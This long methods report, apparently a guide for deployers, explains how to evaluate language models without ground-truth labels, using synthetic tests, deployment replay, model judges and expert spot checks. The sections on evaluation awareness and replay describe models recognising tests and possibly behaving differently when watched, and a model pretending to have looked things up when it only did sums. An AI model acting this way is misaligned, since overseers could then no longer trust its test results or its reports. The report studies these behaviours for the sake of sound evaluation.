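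The software also calculates how much weight to give each judge and item. If judge *j* gives model *m* a score of *s* on item *i*, the model's total is proportional to Σᵢ *d*ᵢ Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *s*. The weight *w*ⱼ is higher for judges that agree with the rest of the panel, and *d*ᵢ is higher for items on which the candidate models' scores differ most.

Apartsin and Aperstein checked the scoring on public science questions with exact answers, where they knew the true ranking. Across 573 answers from three models, the judges' accuracy scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with actual correctness, where 1 is perfect, and the judges put the three models in the right order. In a larger check with 13 models, a plain average of the judges' scores gave a ranking that had a 0.88 correlation with the true one. Applying the weights raised the correlation to 0.95.

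They also showed why fresh questions are worth writing. They trained a very small model to memorise 200 public questions. It scored 100% on them, while the much stronger GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%. When CoEval generated tests for four different fields, three different models came top, so the top model on a general leaderboard would have been the wrong choice in at least two fields.

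These results are good for the scoring, but they are little evidence about the generated tests. The questions with known rankings came from public datasets, and there was no true ranking for the fields where CoEval wrote its own questions. The method has therefore not been tested on what a deployer would most like to know, whether the model that wins on generated cases also wins on real ones. On summaries, where quality is harder to define, the panel's scores correlated with a standard similarity measure at only 0.23, about the same as a single judge's. The weighting also depends on the judges making different mistakes. When Apartsin and Aperstein added five bad judges with a shared error to a panel of four good ones, the bad judges outweighed the good ones and reversed the ranking.

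CoEval gives no weight to items that every candidate answers correctly or that every candidate fails equally badly. This is reasonable when the aim is to tell the candidates apart, but an item that every candidate fails might be the most important one in the benefits agency's test, because it identifies a kind of claim that no available model should handle. CoEval could help the agency choose between models, but it cannot show that the top-ranked model makes serious errors in fewer than 0.5% of drafts.

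### How synthetic tests mislead

Singapore turned its pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Each test lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study, according to the OECD's AI policy database entry, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation (2026) reported that 30 applications had been tested by May 2026. Its *Case Study Compendium* (2026) shows that this total includes the original 17, so the sandbox has added 13. Participants publish their methods and lessons but keep the test results confidential, under the rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), so the case studies show how tests can go wrong but not how often applications fail.

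A model can pass a safety test because it did not understand the question. The AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* describes an assistant that answers employees' questions about insurance and benefits at a Thai technology company. Testers combined 11 threats, 29 methods of attack and four ways of writing, including Thai in Roman letters, to make 1,276 test cases. Native speakers wrote some of the Romanised prompts. Attacks in Romanised Thai succeeded less often than others, but the testers found that the assistant could not properly read them, so the lower success rate was not evidence of better security.

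The benefits agency could make the same mistake. If the model cannot read a photographed form and replies that it has too little information, it has not wrongly refused anyone, so the agency would count no serious error. A model that did this on every difficult claim would have a very low error rate. The agency also has to count unusable drafts, and report the error rate among the drafts that caseworkers could use.

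Tests made of single messages miss other faults. The property company's chatbot was meant to keep some users from seeing certain data. In a new session, it correctly refused an indirect request for restricted figures, but it complied when testers made the same request after several legitimate questions. The company fixed this problem and the inconsistent figures, and the testers ran their tests again. Both fixes had worked, but the chatbot now refused to explain how it had reached its answers, though it had explained this well before. Updates to the medical school's voicebot also made it harder to trick but less stable when switching between English and Chinese. Rerunning only the failed cases would miss this kind of damage, so a deployer should rerun the whole set after every change.

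The most serious omission is the person using the model. Bean and colleagues gave their ten medical situations to 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some had help from one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website.

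When the researchers gave the situations directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the people using the models at choosing the action, and better at naming conditions.

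In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, partly because people left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Many users then failed to pick out the right suggestion from those they received. Small differences in wording also mattered. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

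A cheaper alternative is to have a model play the user, which Bean and colleagues also tried. They told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and ran 300 simulated conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 pairings of a model with a situation, they chose the right action in all ten attempts or in none.

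A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which situations cause trouble, but this one hardly did. The researchers fitted a line to predict real users' scores from simulated ones, where a slope of 1 would mean that the two rise together point for point. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing the right action, and between −0.17 and −0.01, or essentially no relationship, for naming a condition. These slopes are imprecise because there were only ten situations per model. A better simulation might do better, and models newer than these, which date from 2024, may get more information from their users. But a deployer would have to compare simulated users with real ones before relying on them, and would then already have results from real users.

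In the benefits example, claimants decide what to write on the form, and caseworkers decide what to do with the model's draft. If the agency's own staff fill in the test forms, the forms will probably be complete, relevant and legible. The agency could instead recruit 60 members of the public, give each a written description of a household and its finances, and ask them to complete the real form at home. The agency would know the facts because it wrote the descriptions, and the omissions and misunderstandings on the forms would be real. These forms would still only approximate real claims, because participants with no money at stake may take less care than claimants or worry less about what to disclose.

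### Replaying real inputs

With replay, testers don't have to imagine what people will send. The largest published trial is by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how they used old ChatGPT conversations to forecast how new models would behave, a method they call deployment simulation.

The method has five steps. The team samples recent conversations at random and cuts each one off just after a user message. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Next, the team sets a grading procedure for each known kind and counts how often it occurs to produce the forecast. After the release, the team applies the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and publishes how far off the forecast was. Few other testing methods end with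 such a check, and it is probably the part most worth copying.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying to users about tool use. They mainly compared replay with a method that used hard prompts, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For behaviours that both methods covered and whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, against 54% for hard prompts. Guessing would give about 50%. Hard prompts may be good for finding faults, but they seem to be a poor guide to whether those faults are becoming more common.

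The forecast rates also correlated with the real ones, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are many times more common than others, so any forecast that gets this broad order right will have a high correlation. Even a forecast that assumed each rate would stay the same might well have one.

Williams and colleagues tested that assumption against replay, and replay did not beat it. For GPT-5.4, the only release for which they fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where rates had moved substantially, but in only three of the nine where they had not. Replay is therefore most useful to a deployer when there is reason to expect a change. Otherwise, the previous model's record is a strong baseline.

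The largest error was for what the team calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums and behaves as if it had looked something up. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the error came from differences between the test set-up and the live system, and hardly any from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, their worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Replay could still discover the behaviour despite badly misjudging its frequency, since they had shown that an audit of replayed conversations would have caught it when it first appeared, in GPT-5.1.

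When a model looks things up or changes records, running it untested on the live system could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, but a crude imitation of the system gives wrong rates. In a separate trial with coding tasks, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools. At first, a checking model mistook the imitation for the real thing in only 11.6% of comparisons. Once the imitating model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. The benefits agency could similarly give its model a frozen copy of the records it would normally search.

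Replay has other limits that engineering cannot remove. Something that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Old inputs also cannot show how people will behave once the system can do something new. Replay provides realistic inputs but does not show which outputs are correct. OpenAI used a model judge (a language model that grades another's outputs) to look for specific kinds of misbehaviour, which is easier than deciding whether a benefit award is right.

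### What to replay without earlier traffic

A deployer with a new service has no conversations of its own to sample. Williams and colleagues tried using WildChat instead, a public collection of conversations that people had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. They had three newer models respond to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time. WildChat was therefore modestly informative when used to predict results in other chatbot conversations. A firm launching a general customer assistant might find it useful, but the benefits agency would learn very little from it because people rarely send chatbots completed claim forms.

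Records of people doing the same kind of work are a better substitute. A company replacing a telephone line with a chatbot can use transcripts of old calls, and the DTA tested its model on past applications from suppliers. Such records usually need preparation. Changi General Hospital had plenty of patient records when it joined the Singapore pilot, but needed new annotations to use them for automated testing. The deployer also needs a lawful basis for reusing people's data, and may have to remove names and other identifying details first.

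For the benefits agency, the best source of test inputs is probably claims for an older benefit. They contain real handwriting, muddled dates, missing payslips and explanations written in the margin. The agency can replay them under the new rules to see whether the model reads the documents correctly, but it can't use the old decisions as labels because the rules have changed. Some new claimants will never have qualified for the old benefit, and the old claims can't represent them. The agency has to write cases for that group until it can collect real ones in a silent trial, in which the model runs on live claims but nobody sees or acts on its drafts. It can then keep a sample of those claims and replay them whenever the supplier changes the model.

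### When the model can tell that it is a test

Models can often recognise a test and might behave differently because of it, just as a person may work more carefully when an inspector is watching. This problem is called evaluation awareness. If models do behave differently, a test result no longer describes what happens in use.

Models are now very good at recognising standard tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious signs, such as exam-like questions or a request to save the answer under a particular file name. Replayed conversations were much harder to spot. On this and two other measures of test awareness, the rates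 for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 real ones. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the AUC, the measure that developers used for the radiology tools. A score of 0.89 means that, given one test and one real conversation, the model rates the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families compared over time, so the problem is likely to grow.

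Li and colleagues also found a weakness in replay. Models write in recognisable styles, and a conversation still carries the style of the model that began it after another takes over. The original model's identity accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in how test-like a conversation seemed, even when the researchers replaced up to nine of its final messages. Replay therefore removes the obvious signs of a test but not all of them. This weakness should matter less for a task like the benefits agency's, where the only input is a form that a person filled in.

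All these figures measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it notices one unprompted or acts on what it notices. Li and colleagues point out that the question itself may prompt the model to suspect a test, and that a model might not answer honestly. Williams and colleagues monitored GPT-5.2's written reasoning in alignment tests and real conversations. The model explicitly considered that its alignment was being tested in between 1.2% and 26.8% of the tests, depending on the type, and in 0.018% of the conversations. Those tests place a model in situations designed to tempt it into misconduct, so the same rates may not apply to drafting letters about benefits.

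An ordinary deployer can make tests less conspicuous with little effort. The agency can send test claims through the same system and in the same format as real ones, and remove giveaways such as round incomes, claimants called Test Person and reference numbers that start at 0001. It can then mix test claims with old real ones, ask the model which are tests, and rewrite those the model identifies correctly. To find out whether recognising a test changes the model's work, the agency can submit the same claims twice, once disguised and once plainly marked as tests, and have caseworkers compare the drafts without knowing which is which. If the marked claims get better drafts, the agency should not rely on results from any test that the model can recognise.

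## Scoring outputs when there are no correct answers to compare with

In the invented benefits example, the agency now has 600 test claims, and it can also run the model on thousands of old claims that nobody has decided under the new rules. Experts have time to grade only a small fraction of the resulting drafts. The easiest way to learn something about the rest is to look for drafts that can't be right, whatever the correct answer is.

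### Checks that need no labels

When programmers don't know a program's correct output, they often use metamorphic testing, which means changing the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output and checking that it does. For example, someone who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still check that a program gives the same sine for 0.7 and π − 0.7.

To apply it, the benefits agency raises the claimant's earnings by 20% in each of its 600 test claims, edits the payslips to match and changes nothing else. Under the invented scheme, higher earnings can lower an award but never raise it. If the award goes up, at least one of the two drafts is wrong, although the test can't show which. A caseworker should confirm the relationship before anyone relies on it, because benefit rules have exceptions. For example, if claimants had to earn a minimum amount to qualify, a pay rise could turn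 a correct refusal into a correct award, and the test would wrongly count this as an error.

The agency also runs every claim ten times in separate sessions, with the settings it will use in live service. Under the agency's published reading of the rules, a claimant is either eligible or not, so if seven drafts award the benefit and three refuse it, at least three contain a serious error. If one draft awards over about 22% more than another for the same claim (1.1/0.9), the two amounts can't both be within 10% of the correct figure, so at least one is seriously wrong.

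Disagreement between repeated runs gives a minimum error rate. If the model writes ten drafts for each of 600 claims, and the drafts split seven to three on 50 of those claims, at least three drafts are wrong for each of the 50. That means at least 150 of the 6,000 drafts, or 2.5%, contain a serious error. The agency still has to adjust for the unusual claims it deliberately put in the test set, but if the minimum stays above 2% after that, it can refuse deployment without labeling any drafts. A minimum of zero is not enough to approve deployment, because a deployer can get close to zero by setting the model always to choose its most probable wording, which removes most of the disagreement between runs but leaves the mistakes.

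For its third test, the agency lists rules that every valid draft must obey. The award must equal the basic rate plus additions minus deductions, every income figure must appear somewhere in the claimant's documents, and any regulation the draft cites must exist. A short program can check every draft against these rules, during and after testing. The citation rule is worth having. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access and found that only about half of the legal provisions they cited were correct. The rest were the wrong provision or did not exist. The agency's program would catch invented regulations, but not real ones that are irrelevant to the claim.

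A model that refuses every claim could pass all three tests, since its awards never rise, it gives the same answer ten times, and its refusals can cite real regulations. So could a model that counts income before tax when the rules require income after tax. Passing a test rules out only the errors that would break the relationship being tested. The agency can add a test for the tax mistake only after thinking of it. It could then raise the tax on a payslip without changing gross pay, which should increase some awards.

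### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Different models may make different mistakes, so agreement between them might be better evidence of correctness than agreement among one model's own answers. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 81% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they agree on 82%, and their shared answers are right 98.8% of the time (81/82). If the two models make identical errors, they agree on everything, and their shared answers are right only 90% of the time.

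If the models' errors are independent, their accuracies can also be calculated from how often they agree. Suppose two models have accuracies *p* and *q*, and each is equally accurate on questions whose answer is yes and questions whose answer is no. Their agreement rate *a* then satisfies 2*a* − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). Three models give three such equations, one for each pair, for three unknown accuracies. If every pair agrees 82% of the time, then (2*p* − 1)² = 0.64 and each model is 90% accurate, provided it does better than guessing.

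Dawid and Skene published a more general version in 1979 to estimate the error rates of human observers. It can start by treating the majority answer on each case as provisionally true. It then estimates how often each observer says yes when the provisional answer is yes and when it is no. It uses those rates to recalculate how likely each case is to be a yes, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize. The method gives more weight to observers it estimates to be reliable. It assumes that, among cases with the same true answer, one observer's mistake doesn't make another observer more or less likely to make the same mistake.

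When that assumption fails, the estimated accuracy is too high. Suppose three models are each 90% accurate but share many of their mistakes, so that any two are both right on 87% of questions and both wrong on 7%. Each pair then agrees 94% of the time, and the equation above gives an accuracy of about 97%. The estimated error rate is about 3% when the true rate is 10%, and nothing in the data would reveal the problem.

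Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, consider independence implausible for models that do the same task, and their method, Semi-Supervised Model Evaluation (SSME), does not assume it. SSME needs several models that give a probability for each possible answer, and a few labelled cases from the same population as the unlabelled ones. Each case becomes a point whose coordinates are the models' probabilities, and cases with the same true answer tend to form a cloud. SSME fits one cloud per answer, letting the data determine its shape, and uses the labelled cases to match clouds to answers. It then estimates how likely each unlabelled case is to belong to each cloud, draws answers from those probabilities, and scores the models against those answers.

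With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, SSME's estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points across five yes/no tasks, such as predicting hospital admissions and detecting toxic comments. The next best method was off by 3.4 points. Compared with using the labels alone, SSME cut the error by a factor of 5.6 with 20 labels but only 1.6 with 100.

An error of 1.5 percentage points may be small enough for choosing between two models, but it is too large for the benefits agency because its target of 0.5% and its limit of 2% are exactly that far apart. Twenty labels also give little protection against a mistake that all the models make with confidence. If such a mistake affects 2% of claims, there is a 67% chance that none of the 20 labelled claims contains it.

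Methods that need no labels from a new domain may be more useful for ranking domains by a model's accuracy than for measuring that accuracy. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, had one model predict where another would fail, then used the predictions to rank US cities or product categories by the second model's accuracy. The rankings were more reliable when the real differences in accuracy were large and when the predicted failures matched the true ones. A deployer can't check that match without labels, but the agency could still use such a ranking to decide which kinds of claim its experts should look at first.

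### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models' errors are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models from one leaderboard on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies made them. Using a second company's model as a check therefore helps less than it would if errors were independent, and probably helps least with the most accurate models.

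These percentages measure how often two models that are both wrong give the same answer. Two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match, so the important figure there is how often both models get the same question wrong, which the 60% does not measure.

Manrique and colleagues' results show the effect more directly. Their 15 models averaged 75% on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. If their errors had been independent, the majority answer would have been right about 98% of the time. It was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

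Some of the overlap came from defects in the questions. A few of the hardest depended on a document the models had not received or on a recent court ruling, and one contained a mistake. The agency's claims will have similar defects, such as a missing page, and several models may well fill the gap with the same plausible guess.

Agreement still had some value. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five, so a unanimous answer was right at least 95% of the time. But those 100 questions were only about a third of the total. On the rest, some models were right and others wrong, and voting could not reliably identify which were right.

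### Model judges and how to validate them

Deployers who need more grades than their experts can supply usually turn to a model judge. Along with the output, the judge usually receives context such as the rules and a scoring guide. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes some newer judges that work through explicit checking steps before reaching a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which helped make the practice common, describes judges that pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or also receive a reference answer. Scores for single answers can miss subtle differences and may shift if the judge model changes. The benefits agency needs an error rate and has no reference answers, so its judge reads one draft at a time, along with the claim and the rules, and flags or passes it.

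To validate the judge, the agency replays 10,400 old claims under the new rules and picks 400 of the resulting drafts at random. Experts flag every draft that needs correcting, however minor the fault, and the judge grades the same 400 without seeing their verdicts. In this invented trial, the experts flag 36 drafts and the judge flags 24, including 20 that the experts also flagged. The judge therefore misses 16 faulty drafts and wrongly flags four good ones.

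The judge and the experts agree on 380 of the 400 drafts, or 95%. But a judge that never flagged anything would agree with them on 91%, and this one missed 16 of the 36 faulty drafts, or 44%. A validation report should therefore give misses and false alarms separately.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge can agree with the truth on most outputs and still rank models wrongly. A judge that agrees on 95% of outputs can overstate or understate a model's score by up to five points, and the size and direction of the error can differ between models. Someone who knows only this agreement rate can't reliably rank two models unless their true scores are more than ten points apart.

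Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated more accurate ones. The overrating was worst for models from the judge's own provider. Kim and colleagues advise checking each pairing of model and judge against ground truth, so the agency should repeat the validation whenever it changes either one.

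Judges are also inconsistent from one run to the next. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that the same judge often gave different scores to the same text, and that in the worst case the scores were almost arbitrary. The agency can measure this inconsistency by having the judge grade the 400 drafts several times.

The labels used to validate a model judge sometimes come from a model too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored only 15 of 54 sets of code, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. As the paper acknowledges, its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with a model, whose mistakes the judge may share.

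A judge may also reliably measure something other than what the deployer needs to know. Manrique and colleagues had judges score free-text legal answers for relevance and correctness. Across the 15 models, the two scores had a rank correlation of −0.46, so a deployer who chose the model with the highest relevance score would probably have chosen one of the less accurate ones. One of the two judge models was also being tested, but a separate judge and human experts who did not know which model had written each answer produced much the same ranking for correctness, with correlations above 0.88. This is good evidence for the order of the models, but it doesn't establish how often any of them is wrong.

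### When several verdicts are defensible

All this assumes that each draft has one correct verdict. Guerdan and colleagues point out that when a form forces a choice between two reasonable verdicts, people and models may choose differently, so the agreement rate partly measures whether they make such choices in the same way.

Suppose the benefits agency asks whether each of 100 letters explains a refusal clearly enough. Sixty plainly do, ten plainly do not, and the other 30 could reasonably be judged either way. The experts are cautious and mark all 30 as unclear. One judge marks those 30 as clear and gets the other 70 right, so it agrees with the experts on 70 letters. A stricter judge marks the 30 as unclear, but also 15 of the plainly clear letters, so it agrees with the experts on 85. The usual validation would therefore select the stricter judge, although it made 15 indefensible judgements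 and the lenient judge made none.

The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. Judges selected by the usual validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected by a method that allowed for several acceptable ratings. Many deployers would see a smaller gap, since 31% was the largest found.

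Their remedy is to have experts mark every verdict they would accept. The agency then has to make a policy decision about what share of experts must object before a letter counts as unclear. Serious errors, which the agency has defined in terms of eligibility and amounts, should produce fewer doubtful cases, but still some.

### Testing a judge with no labels at all

In *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, de Wynter (2025) proposes the No-Data Algorithm, a way to test a judge without labelled data. It requires a rubric, or list of yes/no criteria. To defend its verdict on an item, the judge has to produce a similar item that it says deserves the same verdict. A verifier then chooses at random whether to check that the parts of the original have counterparts in the new item that meet the same criteria, or that both items get the same results on the rubric as a whole. De Wynter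 concludes that an untrustworthy judge has a (1/4)ʳ probability of passing *r* rounds, or 1.6% for three rounds.

The proof does not seem to support that figure. A judge that has prepared for one of two equally likely challenges will pass half the time, so it has a 12.5% chance of surviving three rounds. More rounds could lower that chance, but the larger problem would remain that neither challenge compares a verdict with the truth. The algorithm assumes that the rubric and a rule for combining its criteria fully determine the correct answer. To connect trust with accuracy, de Wynter also assumes that the judge bluffs on exactly the items it labels wrongly.

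De Wynter's results show that a judge can pass the challenges without being accurate. In a test on strings of zeros and ones, a decision tree (a simple classifier) passed 100% of the challenges but labelled only 62.2% of the strings correctly. OpenAI's o3-mini passed 81.3% and labelled 99.8% correctly. De Wynter interprets a high pass rate with low accuracy as a sign that the judge is uninformed. But a deployer without labels would see only the pass rate, and so would prefer the decision tree.

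The algorithm did better at detecting a judge that was using the wrong criteria. When GPT-4.1 judged chatbot replies in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data, it passed between 86% and 88% of the challenges and matched native speakers' labels 76.3% of the time. With a deliberately unsuitable rubric, it passed only about 1%. De Wynter still used labelled examples to choose the prompts. The benefits agency could use the algorithm as an elaborate metamorphic test of its judge, but if the rubric misstates the new rules, a judge could pass every challenge by applying the wrong rules.

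### Correcting the judge with expert labels

If the agency has some expert labels, it can use them to correct the judge. Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's average over a large number of outputs, then adds the average difference between expert and judge on a labelled subset. Let *J* be 1 when the judge flags a draft and 0 when it does not, and let *E* be the same for the experts. With *N* drafts that only the judge has graded and *n* that both have graded, the estimate is

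(1/*N*) Σ *J* + (1/*n*) Σ (*E* − *J*).

In the benefits example, the judge flags 6% of the 10,000 drafts that the experts have not seen. On the 400 drafts that both have graded, the experts flag 9% and the judge flags 6%, so the estimate is 6% + (9% − 6%) = 9%.

The variance is Var(*J*)/*N* + Var(*E* − *J*)/*n*, which here is 0.0564/10,000 + 0.0491/400, or about 0.000128. This gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 2.2 points. The 400 expert labels alone would also have given 9%, but with a wider interval of plus or minus 2.8 points. Combining them with the judge's verdicts is therefore as precise as using about 640 expert labels alone. Giving the verdicts slightly less weight, with a formula from Dorner and colleagues, would raise this to about 680.

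The correction matters more than the extra precision. Without it, the agency would have reported the judge's figure of 6%, plus or minus 0.5 points. That interval is much narrower than the corrected one, but it lies well below the corrected estimate of 9%, and having the judge grade another 100,000 drafts would only have narrowed it around the wrong number.

The labelled drafts must be a random sample. If experts checked only the drafts that the judge flagged, they would find the false alarms but none of the 16 misses, and the agency would estimate the rate at 5%. Guerdan and colleagues point out that forced verdicts are also a problem here, because the method treats the experts' labels as the truth.

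*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an alternative that builds the judge's detection and false-alarm rates into the estimate. The simplest correction of this kind subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of drafts flagged, then divides by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the benefits example, this gives (6 − 1.1)/(55.6 − 1.1), or 9% again. Reusing rates from an earlier validation would save labels, but the judge may miss more errors on new kinds of claim.

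No correction of this kind works well for rare errors. At the agency's target rate, even a random sample of 400 drafts has a 13% chance of containing no serious errors. If the judge also flags none of them, the estimated correction and its estimated uncertainty are both zero, so the agency is again relying on the judge's uncorrected scores.

### How much labelling a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues show that, however many outputs the judge grades, it can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. In the benefits example *ρ*² is about 0.43, so 400 labels combined with the judge's verdicts can never be worth more than about 700 labels alone.

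Their main result covers judges that agree with the truth no more often than the model produces acceptable outputs. If such a judge agrees at least half the time, *ρ*² is at most 0.5, and the judge can at most double the effective number of labels. The benefits example falls outside this result because the judge agrees with the experts on 95% of drafts, while only 91% of the drafts are acceptable. When the judge makes *ε* times as many mistakes as the model, where *ε* is at most 1, the limit is a factor of 2/*ε*. Here *ε* is 5/9, so the limit is 3.6, well above the 1.6 or 1.7 that the agency achieves.

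As the model improves, the judge has to improve too. Suppose the agency's model reaches its target and makes a serious error in only 50 of 10,000 drafts. A judge that is wrong on 1% of drafts makes twice as many mistakes as the model, so the twofold limit applies. Even if the judge catches all 50 errors, its 100 false alarms mean that each expert label is worth only about 1.5 labels without a judge. A judge therefore helps least when the model is already very good, which is when deployers most want to replace their experts.

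In Dorner and colleagues' tests with yes/no verdicts, using a model as a judge could cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged a much weaker one, and the reduction was often far smaller. Letting the judge give a probability helped somewhat. Earlier studies they cite rarely found that adding a judge was as useful as having more than 1.5 times as many labels.

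The limit applies to random samples and to estimates that are unbiased however the judge's errors are distributed. SSME can get more from 20 labels because it also assumes that cases with the same answer form recognisable clusters. If they do not, its estimate may be wrong without warning. Sampling each type of claim separately can also help a little, but Dorner and colleagues found that with strong models this also rarely more than doubled the value of the labels.

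A more promising exception is work that is much easier to check than to do. The benefits agency can divide its judge's task by how hard each part is to check. It is fairly easy to check whether the income in a draft matches the payslips, and a judge may do this much more accurately than the model drafts whole decisions, so the agency could need only a few expert labels for this part. Checking whether the model has applied a new rule correctly is probably as hard for the judge as applying it was for the model, so the agency should expect to spend most of its experts' time on that.

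## Expert spot checks: how many, by whom, and what they can show

All the corrections in the previous section relied on experts grading a sample of drafts correctly. A spot check is an expert review of a sample of outputs, and for many deployers it is the best evidence they will have before launch. It is also easy to overrate, because a few hundred checks reveal little about rare errors, and experts miss errors and disagree with each other.

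### Running a spot check

The reviewers should know the work well and have no stake in the result. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed protocol for testing AI in companies, calls for practitioners from the workflow being tested. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) excluded anyone who had published on AI in psychiatry in the past 24 months, because they might expect a particular result.

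In the invented benefits example, the agency picks six experienced caseworkers from outside the project team. None of them wrote the test claims, since the people who did already know the intended answers. The agency also has to set aside time for the checks. In *GDPval* (2025), which compares models' work with that of professionals, experts took over an hour on average to grade each comparison. If checking a benefits draft takes half an hour, 600 checks take 300 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person.

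The agency then writes the rubric. Its main question is a yes-or-no one: does the draft contain a serious error? *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, reports that graders agree more on yes/no criteria than on finer scales, though partly because coarse labels discard information. In one German experiment it cites, examiners' grades for a mock exam were spread over 5.25 points without a grading scheme and 2.94 points with one.

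Serious errors can go unnoticed when a rubric adds up points. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a model judge used an examination committee's criteria and answer key to grade three model-written judgments, and gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. The benefits agency therefore asks about serious errors separately and never lets good drafting make up for one.

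The rubric is worth testing before it is used. *Thomson* (2026) recommends screening draft guidelines against a checklist of common gaps before any expert spends time on them. The six caseworkers can then all mark the same 20 drafts and discuss their differences. If a later case forces a change to the rubric, the agency should number the new version and regrade the earlier drafts that the change affects.

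Reviewers also need the whole file. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 cases in which physicians had judged whether a model's medical answer met a set criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. In a subset that other physicians had sorted by type of uncertainty, they disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Caseworkers may therefore disagree more over a file with a missing payslip than over a difficult rule. But the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so complete files will not remove most of it.

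Hiding which process produced each decision takes care. In the psychiatric study, evaluators did not know the hypothesis, which system had produced each transcript, or that the transcripts came in pairs. Small details can still reveal the source. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) gave less weight to comparisons that showed citations, because the choice and style of sources might identify the product. The benefits agency can put all decisions into one template and shuffle them. It can then ask the reviewers to guess which process produced each one. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

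Some drafts should go to a second reviewer who cannot see the first verdict. If the two reviewers disagree, a third decides, and the agency keeps the original verdicts to measure agreement. When the dispute is about what a rule means, the official responsible for the benefit should settle it, and the reviewers should then regrade the drafts that depend on that rule.

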